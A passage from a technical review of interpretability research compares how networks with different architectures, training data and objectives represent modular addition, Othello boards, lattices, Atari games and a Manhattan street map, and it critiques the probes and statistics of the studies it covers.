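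In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that all these networks implement one abstract algorithm. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder limits the answer to a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two cosets have only 10 in common.

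This doesn't work directly for n = 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are adjacent on the circle of some frequency. At frequency 2, the numbers 29, 0 and 30 form one. In their model, a first-layer neuron with frequency f receives

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − s′)/n)

and contributes to the score of answer c in proportion to cos(2πf(c − s − s′)/n). It responds when a is close to s and b close to s′ on its circle, and favours answers close to s + s′. Each frequency leaves several plausible answers, but only the correct one scores highly at every frequency.

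McCracken and colleagues prove that a few frequencies are enough for networks whose output is a sum of Clock scores at randomly chosen frequencies. With five frequencies and n = 59, the correct answer has at least a 90% chance of leading all others by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For n = 5,900, nine frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. In networks with one to four layers, the wave model fitted first-layer neurons closely across architectures, and replacing the neurons' values with the fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged.

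This is good evidence that the networks share their building blocks, but weaker evidence that they share an algorithm, because the definition is very broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that all sinusoidal neurons satisfy their theorem about approximate cosets. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two implementations of the same search procedure, one with a linked list and one with a queue. On this view, the difference that Zhong and colleagues reported, whether a network multiplies its inputs or averages them, is an implementation detail.

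The experiments also showed differences between architectures. After the first layer, neurons in MLPs without attention could still be described by separate waves in a and b, while describing those in transformers also required waves in the sum a + b. The input format had an even larger effect on the number of frequencies learned. An MLP with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number learned all the available frequencies (29 for n = 59). With trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer, it learned only a few.

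### Discs and tori

Several of the same researchers then compared the shapes of the representations directly. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks with four architectures on addition modulo 59. All four architectures learn one embedding for each number and use it for both inputs. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to an MLP, while MLP-Concat places them side by side. The other two are Zhong and colleagues' transformers with uniform attention (α = 0) and learned attention (α = 1).

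Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the neurons by frequency and examine their values before the ReLU. If a neuron's input has the form cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), its shape depends on the two phases. Suppose φ = φ′ in every neuron. The whole group then varies along only two coordinates,

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb),

and the input pairs fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the group needs four:

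(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb).

This shape is a torus, the surface of a ring, because a and b each run around their own circle. Neurons of this form cannot produce the Clock's representation, which is a single circle of sums.

In the example networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in MLP-Add and both transformers. MLP-Concat needed four directions of about equal importance. The result for the transformer with learned attention was surprising because Zhong and colleagues had classified that network as a Clock.

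A topological test used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. Across 100 seeds for each model, the first layer was mostly a disc in MLP-Add and both transformers, and a torus in MLP-Concat. Later layers moved towards a circle in all four. Betti numbers do not distinguish a broad ring from a thin circle, because both have one loop. The scores of MLP-Add and the transformers formed a broad ring, because they still depended on a − b, and those of MLP-Concat were closer to a thin circle.

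Another test recorded the input pair to which each neuron responded most strongly. If the neuron's phases match, that pair has a = b. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between distributions that is zero if they are identical) between architectures for this test and for Zhong and colleagues' two measures. Values are comparable only within a column.

| Pair of architectures | Strongest input pair | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
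|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| MLP-Add and uniform attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| MLP-Add and learned attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| MLP-Concat and uniform attention | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| MLP-Concat and learned attention | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that MLP-Add and the two transformers are nearly the same. They also conclude that MLP-Concat differs but belongs to the same family, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. The phase results support this fairly well. All the differences are statistically significant, but with 20,000 sampled points per architecture, even small differences would be.

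The other columns fit the conclusion less well. Gradient symmetricity separates the two transformers strongly, and MLP-Add is far from both. According to the appendix, the transformers are far from vector addition, which fits poorly with the main text. But a large discrepancy only means that two distributions overlap little. If one architecture always scored 1.00 and another always 0.98, the discrepancy would be large even though the networks were almost alike. For individual networks, neither of the older measures always distinguished the two kinds of attention.

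Learned attention also does a little of what the Clock requires. Some first-layer neurons in those transformers respond partly to a wave in a + b, which adding the embeddings cannot produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these models as a weak nonlinearity. The full Clock therefore seems to be rare or absent, but Zhong and colleagues were right that attention changes the computation.

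### Placing the differences on the ladder

The largest difference in format comes from the random seed. Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers that differed only in their seeds, and the learned frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values. According to He and colleagues, the initial weights determine which frequencies a network learns, because within each neuron the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned outgrows the others.

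Two circles with different frequencies each identify every number modulo 59, but no linear map turns one into the other, and their CKA is exactly 0. If two networks each use four equally strong circles and share one, the CKA of their embeddings is 0.25. If the frequencies were drawn at random, the CKA would average about 0.14. On the ladder of equivalences, the embeddings from these seeds are equivalent only up to an invertible nonlinear map. McCracken and colleagues remove the difference by renumbering the inputs so that every frequency becomes 1. The renumbering reveals the common pattern, but it is not a change of coordinates in the ladder's sense, because it matches the response to one input with the response to a different input.

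The disc, the torus and the Clock's circle differ in another way. They distinguish different numbers of input pairs:

| Shape at one frequency | Distinct points for n = 59 | Input pairs it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | 3,481 | None |
| Disc | 1,770 | The same two numbers in either order |
| Circle of sums | 59 | All pairs with the same sum |

These are different partitions, so the difference is substantive under the definition used for histories. But the task needs only the 59 sums, and each shape preserves them. All four architectures can be treated as equivalent when asking whether the networks discover the cyclic structure of the numbers, but there is reason to separate MLP-Concat, and perhaps also the two kinds of attention, when asking which steps lead to the answer.

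The choice between disc and torus also affects how reliable a single frequency is. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases, the torus case, adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider, even if all neurons have the same frequency. Because the two phases are independent and uniform, the average contribution depends only on a + b − c, so opposite inputs such as 30 and 0 cause no special difficulty.

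The manifold study also compares shapes without intervening on them. An interchange intervention on the disc in both transformers would test more directly whether they share an algorithm.

### From one addition to many

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) found that recurrent networks trained on modular addition learn circular features, as transformers and MLPs do. Removing any single frequency did little harm to these networks, but removing several drastically worsened their performance. Circular features can also appear when addition is only part of the task. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer learned to add numbers, some of which were given as variables, and the inputs to one of its neurons almost perfectly matched a known solution for modular addition.

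We can treat modular addition as a very small changing world. If a is the position of a dial with 59 marks and b is the distance someone turns it, the network predicts the dial's position after one turn. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, treat it this way, as the shortest case of combining a sequence of k elements. They find that two-layer networks learn similar wave-like features for longer sequences, but need a width on the order of 2ᵏ. Recurrent and deeper networks do not need this width because they combine the elements one after another or in pairs, as with the cups.

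For two elements, 2ᵏ is 4, but for twenty it is about a million. Networks that agree on a single addition can therefore still differ greatly on a longer sequence.

Starting at 2 on the dial and turning by 5 leads to the same position as starting at 5 and turning by 2, so a network that only has to add can treat the two cases alike. If it then has to undo the turn, the correct answer is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. MLP-Concat could learn to give both answers because it receives the two numbers separately. MLP-Add could not, however long it trained, because the sum of the embeddings is the same in both cases.

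## Board games, lattices and Atari in different architectures

A sum modulo 59 is a single number, but the state of a board game or video game has many parts, so networks with different architectures can differ in more ways. They can differ in location (where in the network the state is readable), format, or content (which states they distinguish). Researchers have compared learned world models on Othello, the line of five positions and Atari games, but their methods do not always separate these three kinds of difference.

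### Othello in seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard trained GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 to predict Othello moves. After training on nearly 24 million synthetic games, every model had an illegal top prediction in less than 0.1% of cases. The researchers then compared the models' activations with one another instead of training probes to predict the board state.

If F₁ and F₂ are the activations of two models at the last decoder layer, the task is to find a matrix W that minimises

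‖WF₁ − F₂‖.

Yuan and Søgaard did this in two ways, both taken from research on matching the vocabularies of different languages. The first method paired the two models' activations after the same moves in 1,000 games and fitted W by Procrustes alignment. The second used no paired data. An additional network learned to tell the first model's mapped activations from the second model's activations, while training adjusted W to make the two indistinguishable. Procrustes alignment then refined W. The score for both methods is the average cosine similarity of the aligned activations.

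The similarity scores for seven pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%, and Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn similar features despite their different architectures. But all seven models are transformers. The main difference in design is that Bart, T5 and Flan-T5 have a separate encoder that reads the input, while the other four have only a decoder. This had no obvious effect on similarity. On synthetic games with paired data, similarity averaged 86% for the three pairs that mixed the two designs and 79% for the four that did not.

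It is also unclear how high the scores would be for models that had learned nothing about Othello. Yuan and Søgaard report no scores for untrained models, for models that differ only in their seeds, or for deliberately mismatched positions. Cosine similarity can be high just because all activations share a large common component. For Bart and T5 on championship games, the score was higher without paired data (85%) than with it (69%), even though paired data should only help. So the score may partly measure something other than how similarly two models arrange the same positions.

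Yuan and Søgaard also compared less accurate versions of the models, trained on 20,000 games. With that many synthetic games, the top predictions of the six models in these pairs were illegal 27% to 38% of the time. Moreover, similar activations in the last layer may not reflect similar representations of the board. That layer is closest to the output, so two models could have similar activations there because they predict similar moves.

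Yuan and Søgaard claim that the models reach up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", or matching a model's features to the right squares of the board without examples of correct matches. However, their tables report only the similarity between models, so it is hard to tell what evidence supports this figure. The games they illustrate provide some separate evidence of spatial structure, because the square whose embedding was closest to that of the model's preferred move was next to it on the board.

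The study therefore suggests that different transformers may encode Othello in formats that a linear map can align. It provides little evidence about where in the networks this encoding occurs. It compared all layers only for GPT-2 and Flan-T5, and found that corresponding upper layers were the most similar.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues compared architectures that differ much more, and they tested what the networks learn next, not what their activations contain. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

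1. Assign each state of the world a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 histories, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Record the network's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 different datasets.

A network that has learned the world should give two histories the same label whenever they lead to the same state, whatever the labels are. Write m(x) for the fine-tuned network's prediction after history x, and φ(x) for the state. The two scores are

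respecting state = Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 1 respects state perfectly without distinguishing any states. A network that gives every history its own arbitrary label does distinguish states, but it gives different labels to histories that lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

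The two worlds are Othello and the lattice, which is the line of five positions with an extra move for standing still. Before fine-tuning, every network's top prediction was a valid move 100% of the time on the lattice and at least 99.2% in Othello. The table gives each score first for a network that started fine-tuning from random weights, then for one that had learned to predict moves.

| Network | Lattice, respecting state | Lattice, distinguishing state | Othello, respecting state | Othello, distinguishing state |
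|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

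On the lattice, the trained LSTM scores highest and the trained transformer lowest. The transformer also does worse than the others on shorter lattices. The limits on state tracking are unlikely to explain this. The sequences contain only valid moves, so the position is always 1 plus the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, and attention is well suited to counting.

Depth is a more plausible explanation. On the lattice, the LSTM and the plain recurrent network had two layers because they trained better that way. The transformer had 12 layers and the Mambas had 24, which is roughly equivalent to 12 transformer layers. All the networks had 768-dimensional embeddings. A shallow network and a deep one may generalise differently from 100 examples even if both represent the position equally well, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence.

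In Othello, where the recurrent networks had six layers, the architectures ranked differently. The LSTM scored lowest for both respecting and distinguishing states, and the transformer scored highest for respecting them. But the transformer respected states just as well without any training on Othello, and training made all five architectures worse at distinguishing states.

The choice of test games may partly explain the untrained transformer's score. Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that reach the same board by playing the same moves in different orders, along with the shorter sequences that begin each opening. Any two of these sequences that contain the same moves will often lead to the same position. Attention with random weights averages almost uniformly over earlier tokens, so an untrained transformer may already treat reordered moves alike. An untrained recurrent network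 has no such tendency, and the plain recurrent network scored only 0.228 for respecting states.

The ranking also depends on the number of fine-tuning updates. After ten updates, the LSTM had the highest score of the five networks for respecting states in Othello, 0.805, but after 100 it had the lowest, 0.563. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for respecting states fell from 0.862 to 0.578, while its score for distinguishing them rose from 0.363 to 0.853. The scores therefore depend on both the architecture and the fine-tuning procedure.

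### Positions with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by which moves are legal. On the lattice, this gives code (c), which separates the two edges and treats all the positions between them as one state. In Othello, it groups many different boards together because they allow the same moves.

To test this, they calculated separate scores for distinguishing pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. Scores were lower for pairs with the same legal moves in all five architectures and both worlds. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.458 on these pairs and 0.625 on the others, while Mamba scored 0.485 and 0.729. The difference was largest for the plain recurrent network (0.521 and 0.798) and smallest for the LSTM (0.519 and 0.610). Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted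 board contained errors, it often had exactly the right set of legal moves.

Scores around 0.5 indicate that the networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, but don't merge them completely. If they did, their world models would differ in content from the game. The tendency appears in every architecture, so it probably has more to do with next-move prediction than with architecture, although a transformer trained on Manhattan street routes complicates this explanation. The tendency also doesn't explain the transformer's low scores on the lattice. The gap between the two kinds of pairs was about 0.08 for both the transformer and the LSTM, so the transformer was worse at distinguishing all positions, including the edges.

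### What adaptation can miss

The fine-tuned network's predictions depend on the format it starts from, although Vafa and colleagues describe their probe as insensitive to equivalent representations. Their description is true of the probe's definition, which depends only on whether two histories lead to the same state. But if the random labels separate odd positions from even ones, a linear output can learn them from the indicators of code (a) but not from the single number of code (b). A network that uses code (b) may then give positions 2 and 3 the same label and lose points for failing to distinguish them, even though it represents both.

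Othello has the same problem on a larger scale. If a network encodes the contents of each square linearly, two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations, so the network will tend to give them the same label when it has only 100 examples to learn from. It can therefore score low on the inductive bias probe even if a linear probe, such as the one Nanda and colleagues trained, recovers the board accurately. The inductive bias probe measures which functions a network learns easily, and this depends on the format of the network's representations and its training procedure, as well as on what the representations contain.

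Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues indicates that the networks had learned more about the board than the probe suggests. They fine-tuned the networks on three properties of the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. Training on Othello first helped every architecture with all three. For the first property, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%, Mamba-2's from 82.1% to 97.0% and the LSTM's from 78.6% to 90.1%. The plain recurrent network improved least, from 75.5% to 79.2%.

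Vafa and colleagues compare these results with the ratio

respecting state / (1 − distinguishing state)

and conclude that networks with better inductive bias scores also transfer better. However, they report the strength of the correlations without their sign. Calculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three properties, which match the reported strengths almost exactly but are all negative. Networks with a higher ratio did worse.

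The untrained plain recurrent network accounts for much of this. Its ratio is about 23, while every other network's is below 5, and it transferred poorly. Without it, the correlation for the edge squares is still about −0.44. A correlation across ten networks can't establish that a higher ratio is harmful, but this one doesn't support ranking the architectures' world models by their inductive bias scores.

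### The ball in two Atari simulators

Unlike an Othello network, a simulator of an Atari game receives the screen, so much of the state is already visible in the input. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* compares two such simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each frame into a 4-by-4 grid of tokens, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a U-Net.

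The study fitted probes to 10,000 frames from each game, using the positions stored in the Atari's memory as the correct answers. The main measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, the best layer of IRIS reached 0.85 with a linear probe and the best layer of DIAMOND reached 0.81. With a nonlinear probe, both reached 0.91. The vertical position was harder to read from either simulator, with linear scores of 0.58 and 0.57.

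Both scored above 0.99 for the paddle and the score display, but a probe on the raw pixels did too, so these results are no evidence of learning. The ball is a more informative test because its position could not be read linearly from the pixels. The study's random network is a less convincing baseline than the raw pixels, because it failed even for the paddle, which suggests that it had scrambled information that is easy to read from the input.

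The two simulators have similar content in their best layers, but their profiles across layers look very different. In IRIS, the ball's position is about equally readable throughout. The tokeniser, which converts the frames into tokens, already scores 0.83, and the transformer's layers score between 0.84 and 0.85. In DIAMOND, the linear score is as low as −1.45 in the early stages, rises to 0.78 in the last stage before the bottleneck, peaks at 0.81 in the bottleneck and falls again as the image expands.

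The difference between DIAMOND and IRIS is partly in how they encode the ball's position, as well as where. At one of DIAMOND's later stages, the linear probe scored −0.27, but the nonlinear probe reached 0.91. At the bottleneck, the nonlinear probe scored roughly 0.85, only about 0.04 better than the linear probe. The ball's position is therefore at least as recoverable after the bottleneck as in it, but it is easiest to read linearly at the bottleneck. A researcher building a linear monitoring tool would have to read DIAMOND at the bottleneck, but could read IRIS at almost any layer.

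Even this difference depends on the game. In Pong, the best linear scores for the ball were 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, and the later stage that had scored −0.27 in Breakout scored 0.95. The study describes the two profiles as properties of the architectures, but notes that the shape of DIAMOND's depends on the game. Pong has no bricks and fewer objects, which may make the ball easier to encode linearly throughout the network.

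The causal evidence covers only IRIS, and whether the position that probes can read from DIAMOND has any causal role remains untested. In Breakout, the study shifted the activations at layer 5 of IRIS along a probe's direction and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger shifts had larger effects, with a correlation of 0.97, and shifting the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting the ball's. But a large enough shift in almost any direction would disturb a network, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't report whether the ball appeared in the new position, which would be equivalent to checking for the right legal moves in Othello.

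### Readable states and reliable simulations

A simulator can move the ball incorrectly even when a probe for the ball is accurate. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the simulators of five agents that normally alternate between playing the real game, updating their simulator and improving their policy inside it. Lu and colleagues froze the finished simulators, trained new policies entirely inside them, and then had these policies play real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21.

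| Simulator | How it predicts | Original agent | New policy from the frozen simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Recurrent state | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | Diffusion of frames | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | Transformer | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | RetNet over tokens | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | Transformer | 18.7 | −21.0 |

RetNet is a network that can process a sequence in parallel, like a transformer, or step by step, like a recurrent network. When an independent policy controlled the frozen simulators, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle disappeared, and some actions had no effect. Each of these errors occurred in more than one architecture. The original agents could still succeed, perhaps because their simulators only had to be accurate near the situations their current policy encountered. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the simulators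 during training. Two of the five agents clearly got worse, which only partly supports it.

These results come from one trained simulator per architecture, each with its own data and learning method. For a more controlled comparison, Lu and colleagues trained every architecture three times on the same 100,000 recorded steps of Pong and trained all the policies with the same method. DIAMOND again did best, at −9.6, while the others scored between −16.8 and −21.0. However, the recordings came from a DIAMOND agent, and the simulators ranged from about 10 million to 220 million parameters.

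Much of the weakness also did not depend on the architecture. Adding a penalty for errors in the ball's pixels raised the scores of four simulators by 6 to 12 points, more than the difference between most of the architectures. STORM did not improve, probably because its main fault was responding poorly to actions.

Probes on single frames test memory even less than they test dynamics, since the ball is usually on the screen. Mazes require more memory, because the player sees only a small part at a time. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) probed recurrent world models for the layout of the walls and the locations of objects. The models beat a baseline without memory but were far from perfect, and in mazes of 15 by 15 squares they barely beat that baseline on walls. Guessing the same layout every time was right for 78% of the wall squares, so a probe accuracy of 80% would be very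 little evidence that a model remembers the walls.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a stricter standard that includes the dynamics. Let f be the rule by which an action a changes the real state s, f̂ the rule that the model has learned for its own representation, and r the function from states to representations. The model is faithful if

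f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for all states and actions, and if r never gives two states the same representation. The first condition requires that predicting the next representation gives the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it. The second excludes differences in content. Any invertible change of format is allowed.

An experiment with a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole illustrates why probes alone can't test the first condition. The planner had a perfect encoding of the state, but with noise added to the dynamics. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the planner's performance fell.

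They then compared three learned models that received images of this task. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards, TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing images, and LeWM (LeWorldModel) learns only to predict its own next representation. The table shows how well each model's prediction ten steps ahead agreed with the representation it later formed from the actual images, where 100% is perfect agreement. It also shows the error of a nonlinear probe for the velocities of the cart and pole, as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

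| Model | Agreement after ten steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 96.7% | 10.2% |

The models represent velocity about equally well, but their dynamics differ. Better prediction did not mean better control. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 can solve their tasks despite poor long-range predictions, possibly because their policies compensate. LeWM scored only 151 on the cart task from images, compared with 757 when it received the exact state.

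The differences in agreement are hard to attribute to architecture. Each model is scored on its own representation, which may contain more or fewer hard-to-predict details, and only LeWM was trained solely on this kind of prediction. Half of LeWM's training episodes also came from the same kind of random policy as the test episodes, whereas the other two models learned from their own play. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and the results support that conclusion better than they support any ranking of the three models.

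### Joint-embedding models

LeWM belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of a missing or future part of the input instead of its pixels. Despite the name, the family is defined mainly by its training objective. The encoder can be an ordinary transformer, so a JEPA and a model that reconstructs pixels may not differ in architecture in the narrower sense.

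In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) compared two video transformers with different training objectives. V-JEPA 2 predicts representations of hidden patches of a video, while VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs their pixels. They trained a linear probe at each layer to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from about 50% to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition.

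So the location changed little with the objective in these large models. Smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 had no reliable transition, possibly because of their size, data or objective. Joseph and colleagues also examined how the models represent the direction in which a ball moves. The directions form a circle, as the numbers do in modular addition, but the circle is spread over so many dimensions that changing the represented direction required intervening on dozens of them. These encoders only process videos and don't predict the effects of actions, so the results may not apply to simulators such as DreamerV3.

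Comparisons of joint-embedding models have found differences in both the content and the format of their representations. *LeWorldModel* (2026) compares LeWM with PLDM and DINO-WM on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Probes recovered the positions of the cube and the arm's tip best from LeWM, but the joint velocities and the tip's rotation best from DINO-WM. The paper attributes DINO-WM's advantage to its encoder's earlier training on a large image collection, so the cause is probably the data more than the architecture. In a simpler environment with two rooms, LeWM matched or outperformed PLDM on every probe but was worse at planning, another case in which a more readable state did not lead to better behaviour.

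*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) reports a clearer difference in format. It changes LeWM's objective so that the model predicts the results of whole action sequences instead of single steps. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, a linear probe recovered the block's angle less accurately from the new model than from the original LeWM, but a nonlinear probe recovered it more accurately.

A linear probe can also fail to identify which variables a model uses. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tested joint-embedding models for physical parameters by fitting linear probes and by checking whether the models' forecasts depended on each parameter. The probes could read some parameters that had no influence on the forecasts but missed others that did. Which parameters the probes could read depended on what the model had learned to predict.

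## The effects of training data, objective and size

The simulators and joint-embedding models in the Atari and robotics studies differed in data, objective and size as well as architecture. Experiments that keep the architecture the same, or nearly the same, and change something else help show how much of the difference those other factors could explain. Some of these changes had very large effects.

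### A street map inside a transformer

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride is a sequence of tokens that gives the origin, the destination and every move, such as "N" or "SW". The best network, trained on random walks, made legal moves 99% of the time. But the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan, and they concluded that the network was far from having learned the real map.

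Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from when the taxi was there. They estimated the taxi's position on new rides by finding the average closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method correctly identified 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time, although the rides never include the names of the intersections along the way.

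Beckmann and colleagues confirmed with an intervention that the network uses this code. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its current intersection, and added the direction for another intersection, from which a different move leads to the same destination. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8.0% of cases when they used the directions of random intersections.

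The activations also encode how streets connect the intersections. For each of the eight possible moves, Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which intersection the move would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections not used to train them, compared with 0.03% when the labels were shuffled.

The network tracks the taxi with something like a recurrent update. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position code at all earlier tokens reduced the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the codes for the earlier moves reduced it only to 99.0%. The transformer therefore relies mainly on the taxi's recent positions and does not add up the whole route again at each step, although attention gives it access to every move.

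### Why faulty routes do not prove a faulty map

To reach a destination, the network needs both a map and the destination's direction. Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the activations that encodes this direction. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, meaning that they followed real streets, but the success rate on the longest trips fell from 94% to 23%. Failed trips alone therefore don't show that the network's map is wrong.

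The illegal moves have a different cause. The network encodes 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activation space, with 90% of the variance in 244 dimensions, so the directions for different intersections overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make another intersection's direction the strongest. The network may then output a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real position.

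The test that produced the tangled map made this more likely. The median distance from origin to destination was 32 moves in the test, compared with 9 in training. On a long trip, the taxi could still be at least 20 moves from its destination after making 60, which almost never happened in training. These situations made up 5.4% of the test but accounted for 57.4% of the trips that ended in an illegal move.

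Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the direction for the correct intersection after every move. The share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This improvement would be hard to explain if the network's map were wrong, since the intervention only adds information about the current position on that map.

Vafa and colleagues had also tested whether the network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same place, and it often failed. Yet in all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes correctly identified the shared intersection. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, so the test largely measures how difficult the rest of the trip is.

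This evidence shows that a network can produce bad routes without having a bad map, but this network still navigates unreliably. Strengthening the position signal raised its score on the test of continuations only from 0.524 to 0.691. The same problem could affect comparisons between architectures, because a transformer and an LSTM might have equally accurate maps but differ in how reliably they track their position.

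### Affordance packing

The directions for intersections with the same legal moves tend to be close together, an arrangement that Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. This figure is slightly inflated, because the group's own average includes the direction being tested.

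Packing makes overlap less harmful. If the network confuses two intersections that allow the same moves, its next move will still be legal, and the positions it has stored for earlier moves can help it recover. Most confusions during the long trips were harmless in this way.

The inductive bias probe had shown a similar tendency to group states by legal moves, which Vafa and colleagues considered a weakness. In the Manhattan network, however, the grouping affects the distances between states without merging the states.

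Training for longer can also greatly change how many states a network distinguishes, even with the same architecture, data and objective. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network, 384 units wide, through 300,000 updates. After 1,500 updates, its position code gave the exact set of legal moves for 86.8% of intersections, but only 8.8% of intersections could be identified at least 90% of the time. By the end, the figures were 98.8% and 99.6%.

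### Routes, width and objective compared

Beckmann and colleagues also compared five trained networks. In the table, an intersection counts as identified if the method based on averages is right at least 90% of the time. The token counts include repeated passes through the same data.

| Training routes | Layers × width | Tokens in training, billions | Intersections identified | Layer used | Streets identified by probe | Test trips without an illegal move |
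|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 × 768 | Not reported | 12.7% | 6 | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 48 × 1,600 | 8.4 | 17.1% | 43 | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 4.7 | 99.6% | 18 | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| Random walks | 48 × 384 | 28.4 | 99.7% | 40 | 81.9% | 96.7% |
| Random walks, also predicting the next latent state | 48 × 384 | 28.4 | 99.9% | 36 | 94.8% | 97.3% |

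The second and third networks have the same architecture and size, so the gap between 17.1% and 99.6% must come from their training. That training differed in the amount of data as well as the type of route. The random walks contained nearly three times as many distinct tokens as the other corpus, and the network trained on them went through them once, while the other network made five passes through its own corpus. The network trained on exact shortest paths had only 12 layers and an even smaller corpus of about 0.12 billion tokens.

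One plausible reason for the effect is that a random walk can leave an intersection by any street, so a network needs the legal moves at the taxi's exact position to predict it well. On a shortest path, the direction of the destination is a much better guide to the next move, and the networks trained on such paths did learn usable information about compass direction.

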